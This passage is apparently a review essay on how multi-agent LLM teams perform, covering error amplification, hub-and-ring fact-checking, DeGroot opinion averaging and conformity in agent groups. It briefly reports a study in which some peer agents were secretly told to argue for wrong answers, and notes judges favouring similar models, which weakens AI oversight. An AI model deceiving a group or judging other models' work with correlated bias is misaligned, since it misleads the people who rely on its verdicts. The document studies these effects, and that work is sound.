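The study's most widely quoted numbers are its figures for "error amplification", which are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for teams under a lead agent. In a January 2026 post on the study's first version, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many errors as a single agent, and that a lead agent prevents three quarters of them.

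That cannot be right. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks across the four original benchmarks, and 17 times that is more than 900%.

The revised version separates two measures. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

Here P is the fraction of tasks completed. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates on the original benchmarks give 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 under a lead agent. Independent teams failed more often, but by much less than a factor of 17.

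The 17.2 comes from the trace-level measure, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did. They describe it as extra work caused by coordination failures. The figure is odd for the independent teams, whose agents did not coordinate and which scored 0% for coordination failures in the same study. After allowing for other differences, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between trace-level amplification by itself and success.

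The classification of mistakes better supports the idea that lead agents catch errors. Agents lost track of earlier information in 15.8–25.2% of single-agent runs, 24.1% of independent runs, 11.2% of peer runs and 8.3% of runs under a lead agent. Logical contradictions showed a similar pattern. A lead agent therefore seems to reduce particular kinds of mistake, but only by a factor of two or three.

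### What the regression can predict

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The equation explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373) on configurations left out of the fitting.

A version of the equation with only model ability, tools and agent numbers reached 0.360, so the other 16 parameters added just 0.013. Kim and colleagues describe the full equation as the best of the four versions, but it scores worst on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The coordination measures, such as overhead and error amplification, had little chance to help because each has one fixed value per structure, which leaves only five values to learn from.

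Yet the equation picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. The two results are compatible because an equation can be 20 points too high for all five structures and still rank them correctly. The equation had also been fitted to other models' results on the same benchmarks. If single agents do best at Minecraft with eight models, they will probably do best with a ninth.

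The equation did worse on new models. For web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted every time that the hybrid would be best, but the hybrid never was. The best teams, which used either a lead agent or peers, scored 48–50%, while single agents scored 34–45%. These gains over single agents are larger than the web research gains in the main results, which suggests that newer models do not necessarily make teams pointless.

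### The 45% rule and the newer tests

The equation also yields a popular rule of thumb that a team is worth using only if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In standardised units, the coefficient is 0.040 for adding agents and −0.236 for the interaction between adding agents and the single agent's score. The two effects cancel when the single agent's score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%.

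The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the location of the line is very uncertain. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues offer the line as a practical guide, not a universal law.

In their check on the software and terminal benchmarks, the rule predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 cases, but that check compared the single agent with the best of four teams. Across all 18 published cases, the leader-and-analyst team lost to the single agent in all nine where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the nine where the single agent scored less, the team won five, tied two and lost two. On these tasks, the rule is much better at predicting when a lead agent will lower the score than when it will raise it.

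*PACE* (2026) adds that high and low scores come from different benchmarks and models, and that scores near 100% have little room to rise. Gains on hard tasks may also come from extra computation.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also point out that when bad luck lowers the single agent's score, it raises the team's apparent gain. If 80% of the variation in single-agent scores is real and 20% is luck, a regression of the gain on the single agent's score will tend towards a slope of −0.2, even if ability has no effect on the gain.

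They avoided this by measuring a model's ability on other tasks, and then tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. In the team, a lead agent spoke to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy adviser answered questions about the rules. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. The rule had predicted that the team would do better in two of the 13, but the team scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower in those two. When the limit on tokens was removed, the team matched the single agent in one of them, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens, and still scored 10 points lower in the other.

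This is strong evidence against that particular team, but its design had a serious flaw. The lead agent wrote orders without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change records went through exactly as written. A fix raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment with it. Running out of tokens also accounted for about three quarters of the average loss.

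A cleaner comparison of computation comes from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens. On questions that require chaining several facts together, single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. The proposed explanation uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If a summary S comes only from documents D, it cannot carry more information about the answer A than the documents do:

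I(A; S) ≤ I(A; D)

A lead agent that reads only summaries therefore starts with no more information than an agent that reads everything, and often less. This assumes the single agent can use all the text it is given, so dividing the reading can still help when there is too much for one agent to handle well.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, reused the four team structures with GPT-5.4 to find out which agents contributed most. They did not test an agent working alone, so their study does not replicate the main result. On WorkBench, removing one agent from the team raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. Their independent teams returned the first successful attempt, whereas those in the earlier study joined three outputs together, so the two studies' results for "independent agents" are not comparable.

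### Naming a chief executive

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a looser experiment with newer models. Groups of up to 80 agents shared a forum and code repository and had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another prescribed roles such as programming and play-testing, and a third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad under all three.

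Although one agent had the title of chief executive, the agents under it could still read one another's posts on the forum, so their communication structure was closer to a hybrid than to one in which analysts report only to a lead agent. Also, when every game is bad, a real difference in coordination may not show in the results.

The choice of model mattered more. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the code and abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes. Better coordination on code does not guarantee better group judgement. In the same report, most models' groups did poorly when the decisive facts were split between members.

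Anthropic also compared separate agents with a coordinated group in a search for software vulnerabilities. The 45 coordinated agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which were valid. With Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token. Across the whole search, they had only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

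## Fact-checking through a central agent, a ring and a fully connected group

In Kim and colleagues' teams, the lead agent divided up the task. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judgement directly, because seven agents judge the same claim. Either one agent reads the other six verdicts and decides, or all seven exchange verdicts until they agree.

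The 448 claims come from Snopes, a fact-checking website that published verdicts on them between January and June 2025. Snopes rated 252 of them false, so an agent that always answered "false" would score 56%. The agents cannot look anything up, so they rely on what the model knows and on a background profile that the software generates for each claim. Chen Han and colleagues chose older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) so that the fact-checks would not be in their training data.

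### The structures and the pooling rule

In the star, six analysts each return a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a justification of under 100 words. The seventh agent, the leader at the hub, reads all six responses and gives its own verdict. It is instructed to avoid following the majority. In the hierarchy, four analysts report to two intermediate agents, which report to the agent at the top.

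In the peer structures, each agent reads reports from two neighbours in the sparsest ring, four in a denser one, and all six other agents in the complete graph. In every round, each agent sees its own last answer and its neighbours' reports, then answers again. The agents stop when they all agree or reach a limit on rounds. If they reach the limit, the majority decides.

A formula then adjusts what the models answer. Let yᵢ be 1 if agent i says "false" and 0 if it says "true", and let pᵢ be its confidence. The agent's score is:

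sᵢ = [α pᵢ yᵢ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ yⱼ] / [α pᵢ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ]

The sums cover the agents whose reports agent i reads, and a score above 0.5 means "false". The self-weight α sets how much the agent's own verdict counts. The rule is similar to DeGroot averaging, a standard model in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, but it also takes confidence into account.

Suppose the hub says "true" with confidence 0.9. Four analysts say "false" and two say "true", all with confidence 0.6. At α = 0.75:

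s = (0.25 × 4 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 6 × 0.6) = 0.6 / 1.575 = 0.38

The hub's answer stays "true". It changes to "false" when α falls below 0.57. At α = 0.25, for example, the same reports give 1.8 / 2.925 = 0.62.

The formula adds up the other agents' weights instead of averaging them, so an α of 0.75 means less self-reliance than it suggests. If all agents are equally confident, a hub with six analysts gives itself only a third of the total weight at this α, while an agent in the sparsest ring gives itself 60%. Moving from a ring to a complete graph at a fixed α therefore exposes each agent to more peers and also reduces its weight on itself. Averaging the neighbours first would have kept the self-weight constant and made the effect of density easier to see.

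### Star against complete graph

At α = 0.75, the two structures scored about the same:

| Model | One agent alone | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Chen Han and colleagues report only that standard errors are below 0.09. With 448 claims and accuracy around 0.8, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.02, and the difference between two independent scores a standard error of nearly 0.03. The star and the complete graph differ by 0.02 or 0.03, and neither scores higher every time, so the differences may well be noise.

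*PEAR* (2026) compared fixed structures in text debates without this formula and also found that none was consistently best. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the star scored 0.834 and the ring 0.827 with one model, but with another the star scored 0.722 and the ring 0.757.

The much larger gain over a single agent also needs careful interpretation, because some of it seems to come from the prompt or the background profile. In some of the later tests, GPT-4o analysts who had read nobody else's report scored 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o alone. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, reported 60.0% for GPT-4o alone on the same 448 claims. The change of setup moved the baseline by ten points, several times the gap between the structures.

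The star results give one good reason to use a lead agent. At α = 0, the formula ignores the hub's own verdict, and the star becomes a confidence-weighted vote of six separate analysts, which scored 0.67 with GPT-3.5. At α = 0.75, the star scored 0.80, even though the hub counts for no more than three equally confident analysts. That 13-point gain is hard to attribute to chance. The hub seems to have got useful information from reading the analysts' six short justifications, which the vote could not use.

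The paper's text describes the hub's accuracy as rising monotonically with α, but accuracy falls at α = 1, where the hub decides alone. The fall, if it is real, makes sense because at α = 0.75 and equal confidence, the analysts can overrule the hub only when at least five of the six oppose it, and doubting the hub is reasonable in that case.

The star also needs far less computation, with seven model calls and six reports for the hub to read. Sparse rings could take six or more rounds to approach unanimity. Six rounds require 49 calls, counting the opening answers, and agents read 84 reports in total. Denser networks nearly converged by the fourth round. In a complete graph, four rounds require 35 calls, but agents read 168 reports because each one reads six others every round, so fewer rounds do not necessarily mean fewer tokens.

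### How much depends on the hub

Chen Han and colleagues also ran half of the analysts on the hub's model (its "own" branch) and half on another model, with α at 0.75.

| Hub and own branch | Other branch | Analysts' accuracy: own / other branch | Hub accuracy | Agreement with hub: own / other branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
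| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.78 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.77 |

The first two rows differ only in the hub. Replacing a GPT-4o hub with GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.77, and accuracy fell similarly in the Llama pair. Chen Han and colleagues conclude that the hub's competence limits the team, and that capable analysts don't reliably make up for a weak hub.

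The direction is the same in all three pairs, which helps, but the scores are noisy. GPT-3.5 analysts doing the same job scored 0.67 in the first row and 0.73 in the second, a larger difference than the one between the two hubs.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web research, where strong analysts under a weak lead agent did slightly better than the reverse. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In web research, an analyst can find a fact that the lead agent lacks. Here no agent can search, so a lead agent that knows more about the world has an advantage, and the analysts' reports only partly make up for what a weaker one doesn't know.

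A hub also needs to be good at weighing other agents' answers, which is a different skill from doing the task itself. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model read answers from three analysts and send its own answer back to them for revision, over five rounds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the untrained leader scored 0.731 with its team and 0.734 alone, while a debate among peers scored 0.771. On two reasoning benchmarks, the untrained leader did better with its team than alone. After training on other agents' answers, the leader scored 0.782 on MMLU with its team and 0.757 alone, so about half of its improvement over the original model came from answering the questions better by itself.

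The fixed α also protects a hub from pressure that a model might not resist. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the deciding agent weighed five peers' reports without a formula. Some peers were secretly told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but accuracy collapsed at three. An agent that gives in to three opponents while two peers support it is giving its own view less weight than one peer's, which corresponds to an α below 0.5 in the pooling rule. The star's good results at 0.75 may therefore not carry over to a lead agent that reads the reports and decides without a fixed weight.

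### Does a hub favour its own model?

In all six mixed teams, the hub agreed with analysts that ran on its own model 7 to 13 percentage points more often than with the other analysts. Accuracy doesn't explain this. The GPT-3.5 hub agreed with its own branch 81% of the time and with the GPT-4o branch 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o analysts were right more often. If the hub and the analysts had made independent errors, their accuracies would imply agreement of about 62% with the GPT-3.5 branch and 65% with the GPT-4o branch.

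Chen Han and colleagues call this a same-model alignment bias and suggest that the hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. The formula itself cannot favour a model because it contains only verdicts and confidences, so the bias must come from what the agents report.

But the experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Two copies of GPT-3.5 tend to give the same answer before either sees the other's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a question on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Pairs from the same company agreed even more often. A hub that ignored every report would therefore still appear to favour its own branch.

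Asking the hub for a verdict before it reads the reports would separate bias from shared errors. If it then moves towards analysts on its own model more readily than towards equally accurate analysts on other models, it is biased. Other work makes such a bias plausible. Ko and colleagues found that, on several tasks, wrong peers on a Qwen model misled a Qwen decision-maker more than wrong peers on GPT-4o did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that behave like them, even after controlling for accuracy. I expect a hub to show some of both effects, with shared errors accounting for much of the gap.

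### Dense groups and confident mistakes

Peers were generally more accurate when more links connected them. With GPT-3.5 at α = 0.25, accuracy rose from 0.70 in the sparsest ring to 0.75 in the complete graph. Groups with more links also converged sooner. Chen Han and colleagues measure convergence by the share of agents in the larger camp, which they call a "conformity index" although it doesn't measure conformity. The index started at 0.55–0.65 in sparse rings and passed 0.75 by the second round in denser networks.

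Those starting values look wrong. Seven agents choosing at random between two answers would average 0.66, because at least four always choose the same one, and agents that are usually right should start higher. The ordering of the networks may still hold, but the exact levels are doubtful.

In dense networks, agents risk becoming confident in the mistakes that remain. With GPT-4o, more links and a lower α produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. In the paper's example, seven agents in a complete graph consider the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly say "false" at the start and three say "true". By round three, all seven say "true", and their average confidence has risen from 0.59 to 0.75. They are won over by a story that spiders run to the nearest cover, which might happen to be a person.

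In another example, a ring of seven agents reached a correct verdict. Their average confidence after discussion was 0.73, slightly lower than that of the group that was wrong.

The models must have made the spider mistake by changing their own answers after reading their neighbours' justifications. The formula alone would not flip any of the four correct agents' opening reports at any value of α, because the "false" votes around each of them already outweigh the "true" votes. So peers influence an agent through both the text in its prompt and the arithmetic afterwards, and the experiment never removes the influence of the text. The arithmetic ignores reasons, so an analyst who remembers the decisive fact counts for no more than one who is guessing with the same stated confidence. Results for different values of α therefore show how to weight the reports, and only partly how language models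 conform.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, tested teams in which models do all the revising. Agents from four families of open models answered questions from five benchmarks separately, through a central agent, or after all of them had read each other's answers. Compared with working separately, reading all the answers raised the correlation between two agents' failures by 0.118. Working through a central agent raised it by only 0.012, as one would expect when the other agents never see each other's work. Running two agents on the same model family raised it by 0.104, about as much as having all the agents read each other's answers.

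More shared failures did not mean more failures overall. On TruthfulQA, 25.6% of the agents that were right alone were wrong after all agents read each other's answers. The figure was 23.1% in the hub structure, where every agent except the hub still answered alone, so most of these changes came from models answering differently on a second attempt. Of the agents that were wrong alone, 11.1% became right after the full exchange, compared with 6.0% in the hub structure. Discussion corrected some answers and made the remaining errors more likely to be shared, which fits the pattern in the Snopes groups.

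Denser connections can also make a settled view harder to change. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents played a game whose only goal was to agree on a word. Fully connected groups agreed fastest, and in most settings only a larger stubborn minority could overturn their choice. That stability is useful if the group has settled on the truth, but in the spider group it would give a single late dissenter with the right answer less chance of persuading the others.

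### Would newer models behave the same way?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Chen Han and colleagues expect better models to raise the scores without changing the relative effects, but they did not test this. With newer models, choosing analysts from another company may also protect a hub against its own errors less than it once did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a larger set, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with each other.

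Newer models still disagree about real claims, though, so a hub or a discussion would have many disagreements to settle. In a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, Jordanova (2026) had five frontier models rate 997 claims from the company's users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, and on 23% the most distant verdicts were at least two categories apart.

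Current fact-checking systems can also retrieve evidence, which may matter more than which agents communicate with each other. In *Beyond Detection*, giving a single GPT-4o agent retrieved evidence raised its accuracy on the Snopes claims from 60.0% to 69.4%. A debate between two teams with fixed sides scored 74.1% without evidence and 77.9% with it.

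## Where a discussion among networked agents ends up

In the Snopes experiment, a formula averaged the agents' verdicts for them. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave as if they were averaging opinions when they exchange only text. Twenty agents discussed a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism for 80 rounds. They usually reached agreement about as fast as averaging predicts, but the opinion they settled on differed from the predicted one.

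### DeGroot averaging

The averaging theory dates from a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each agent's opinion is a number, say from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). In every round, agent i replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can read, including its own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that agent i places in agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

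Suppose a hub, H, exchanges opinions with two analysts, A and B, who cannot read each other's opinions. H gives a weight of 1/3 to its own opinion and 1/3 to each analyst's. Each analyst gives a weight of 1/2 to its own opinion and 1/2 to H's.

If every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, and at least one gives some weight to its own opinion, the whole group converges on a single value. That value is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by each agent's long-run influence, π. To find an agent's influence, take everyone who reads it (itself included), multiply each reader's influence by the weight that reader gives it, and add up the results:

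π_H = ⅓π_H + ½π_A + ½π_B

π_A = ⅓π_H + ½π_A

The second equation gives π_A = ⅔π_H, and B's influence equals A's. Since the three must add up to 1, the hub has 3/7 of the influence and each analyst has 2/7.

If the hub starts at 0.9 and both analysts at 0.3, the group settles at (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3) / 7 = 0.56, above the plain mean of 0.5. The hub has more influence only because more agents read it.

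The speed of agreement depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, λ₂, ignoring its sign. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging multiplies a particular pattern of disagreement. In this group, the slowest disagreement to fade is the one between the two analysts, and λ₂ is 1/2. If A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.1, with the hub still at 0.9, they move to 0.7 and 0.5 after one round and to 0.6 and 0.5 after two. The gap between them goes from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. In general, the number of rounds it takes to halve the disagreement is:

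t½ = ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|)

This gives one round at λ₂ = 0.5, about three at 0.8 and between six and seven at 0.9.

### Twenty agents and eight topics

Yazici and colleagues chose topics people argue about online: Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. An opening prompt randomly assigned each agent to love the topic, hate it or be neutral, and instructed it to state its opinion in under 150 words. In each later round, the agent read its own last message and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one.

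In the prompts, "self-confident" agents were told to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80%, and "open-minded" agents 60%. They were to split the rest equally among their neighbours. Most networks were random graphs, in which each possible one-way link exists with a fixed probability, usually between 0.15 and 0.35, so an agent read roughly three to seven others. A few experiments used a ring or a complete graph.

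Yazici and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-5 nano, rate every message from −3 (against) to 3 (in favour), then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. One point on the original scale therefore equals about 0.17 on the new one.

Disagreement among the agents fell sharply. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of their scores dropped from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve. Across 315 experiments, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083, or half a step on the rating scale. In another 108 experiments, the prompts still described agents as self-confident or open-minded but gave no percentages. The final standard deviation in those was twice as high, at 0.165, so some of the agreement came from telling the agents to average.

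The time needed to halve the disagreement also matched the formula closely, and groups with more links converged sooner. But λ₂ depends on self-weights as well as links, and Yazici and colleagues varied the self-confident agents' weight between 65% and 90% to get a wide range of values. In a complete graph of twenty agents, halving the disagreement takes about three rounds if every agent follows an 80% self-weight, and 1.3 rounds if every agent follows a 60% self-weight. The close match is therefore partly evidence that the model follows an instruction to hold on to its own opinion.

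DeGroot's theory failed to predict the agents' final opinions. Its forecasts had a root mean squared error of 0.32, nearly a third of the scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

Those experiments provide weaker evidence about the influence of starting views than they seem to. The starting opinions were an even random mix, so the forecast was usually near 0.5. The large forecast errors mean that groups moved well away from the middle, but because the groups started near the middle, the results don't show where a group would end up if most of its agents started on the same side.

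Yazici and colleagues ran 150 experiments on Bitcoin and veganism in which a large majority of agents began on one side. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to move towards approval. Other models showed similar leanings, though the detailed analysis covers only Gemini. Together with the main experiments, these results suggest that the network largely determines how fast agents agree, while what they agree on depends mostly on the subject and the model's own leaning, and little on where the agents began.

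### Why the speed fits and the destination does not

An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, and *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses this to rule out a family of models. Under DeGroot averaging, no agent can move beyond the most extreme starting opinions. The same limit applies to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a common variant that keeps pulling each agent back towards its own first opinion. The trading agents that Huang and colleagues studied all ended up holding more cash than any of them had proposed at the start, which neither model allows.

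*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a bias to the averaging that does not depend on the starting opinions. A simplified version explains why Yazici and colleagues could find the right speed and the wrong destination. Let every agent give a small weight b to the model's own leaning, m, in each round:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − b) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + b m

Even a weak leaning in the model can determine where a long discussion ends while hardly changing how fast the agents agree. After t rounds, the starting opinions keep a fraction (1 − b)ᵗ of their influence. At b = 0.05, that is 86% after three rounds and 2% after 80. Suppose the hub and two analysts would otherwise settle at 0.56, but the model leans towards 0.2. Their weighted average would be 0.51 after three rounds and 0.21 after 80. The gap between the analysts would be multiplied by 0.475 each round instead of 0.5, which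 would be hard to notice.

The 5% is invented, and the real figure matters a lot because most working teams talk for two to five rounds, not 80. If the leaning is weak, the starting views will keep most of their influence after a short discussion.

The experiment may also have made those views unusually easy to abandon. The instruction to love or hate the topic seems to have appeared only in the opening prompt. Later prompts described the agent as a person in a discussion, so its original stance survived only in its own last message. An analyst with research notes in its context would have more reason to hold its position. Yazici and colleagues also had no agents revise alone for 80 rounds, so they cannot separate the effect of discussion from each agent's drift back to the model's usual opinion. (Copies of one model can produce similar text without exchanging any messages.)

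Even so, the result is a reason for caution when a report is meant to reflect diverse starting views. Suppose the fund tells two analysts to argue that a company is sound, two to argue that it is not, and one to stay neutral. If they talk until they agree and the lead agent writes up the agreement, the report may mostly contain the model's default opinion of the company, presented as the outcome of a debate among five analysts. Rearranging the links between them would mainly change how long they take to agree. It would be safer to give the lead agent the five opening assessments along with the discussion, and have it report what the analysts disagreed about before it.

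### How group size changes a preference

A model can also lean differently in a group than it does alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a "naming game" that involves no discussion. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and both gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters, and nobody tells them they belong to a group.

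Because running thousands of agents this way would be expensive, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then simulated groups by drawing from those probabilities. They used eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B.

Groups of 24 departed from their members' preferences in three ways:

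- **Amplification.** Agents that slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference would suggest.
- **Creation.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, groups of three settled on "African" over "White" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 essentially always. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can fill every agent's memory with one word and determine the outcome. In a large group, these chance effects average out, so the outcome depends on the model's systematic response to mixed histories.

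How Flint and colleagues measured the individual preference helps explain the reversal. They measured it with an empty memory, before an agent had met any others. The group's choice depends on what agents do after a run of matches and mismatches, when the same model can lean the other way.

The team size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". A developer therefore can't test one agent, or a team of three, and assume that a team of 24 will have the same preference. A small team's choice can also change from one run to the next. A team of ten GPT-4o agents that chose "African" in one run would have more than a one-in-four chance of choosing "White" in the next.

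The game rewards agreement and provides no evidence for either word, so it is very different from analysing a company. In a version where agents also gave short reasons, groups still developed new preferences, which were stronger in larger groups, but Flint and colleagues say reversal needs more testing in that version. The "misalignment" in their title means a gap between the group's choice and its members' preferences, not a conflict with human values.

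### Agreement among a thousand agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), asked how large a group can become before it fails to agree at all. Each agent starts with one of two options chosen at random, with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one randomly selected agent reads a list of everyone else's current choices and chooses again. The prompts never told agents to follow the majority or reach agreement, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Since the others' choices carry no evidence about which option is better, an agent that follows them is simply conforming.

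Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. For nearly every model tested, the chance that an agent picks the first option fits a single curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between models. Suppose 60% of the group favours the first option, so m = 0.2. At β = 1, an agent picks that option with 60% probability, so the majority stays the same size. At β = 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority grows. The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up.

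A β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but full agreement among N agents requires a β of about ½ ln N. Below that, a few agents keep deviating at random. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, the majority force β fell as the group grew, which limits how large a group can reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimate the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The timing for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, so its limit is unknown.

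This is compatible with the finding that larger groups in the naming game become more predictable, because De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that gets longer as the group grows, whereas agents in the naming game remember only five encounters. The fall in β may also be a feature of older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while the effect of the model's own bias tended to shrink.

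With a strong majority force and a weak bias, an early majority can keep a group on an option its members would not choose alone. In Yazici and colleagues' discussions, by contrast, the model's leaning could overcome a large starting majority. This may be because their agents read and wrote 150-word opinions, which brought the model's view of the subject into every message. Agents that see only a list of choices have little to go on except the majority. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has yet compared the two formats on the same topics.

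### What happens in human groups

People's estimates also converge when they see each other's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, gave five estimates per question and were paid for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing.

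Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates but barely changed the error of the group's combined estimate. (Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean because a few huge guesses distorted the arithmetic mean.) The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, which made the range a less reliable guide to the truth. Students who saw others' estimates nonetheless became more confident than those who did not.

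An exact identity connects these quantities:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

Individual error is the squared distance from each estimate to the truth, collective error is the squared distance from the group's mean to the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from each estimate to the mean. In the earlier example, the hub starts at 0.9 and the two analysts at 0.3. If the truth is 0.5, collective error is 0 before they talk, while diversity and average individual error are both 0.08. After they settle at 0.557, diversity is 0 and both kinds of error are about 0.003. Each agent is now much closer to the truth, but their average is slightly further away. So when diversity falls and collective error stays the same, as it roughly did in Zurich, average individual error must fall. Someone who was going to average the Zurich estimates anyway would have gained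 almost nothing from the exchange.

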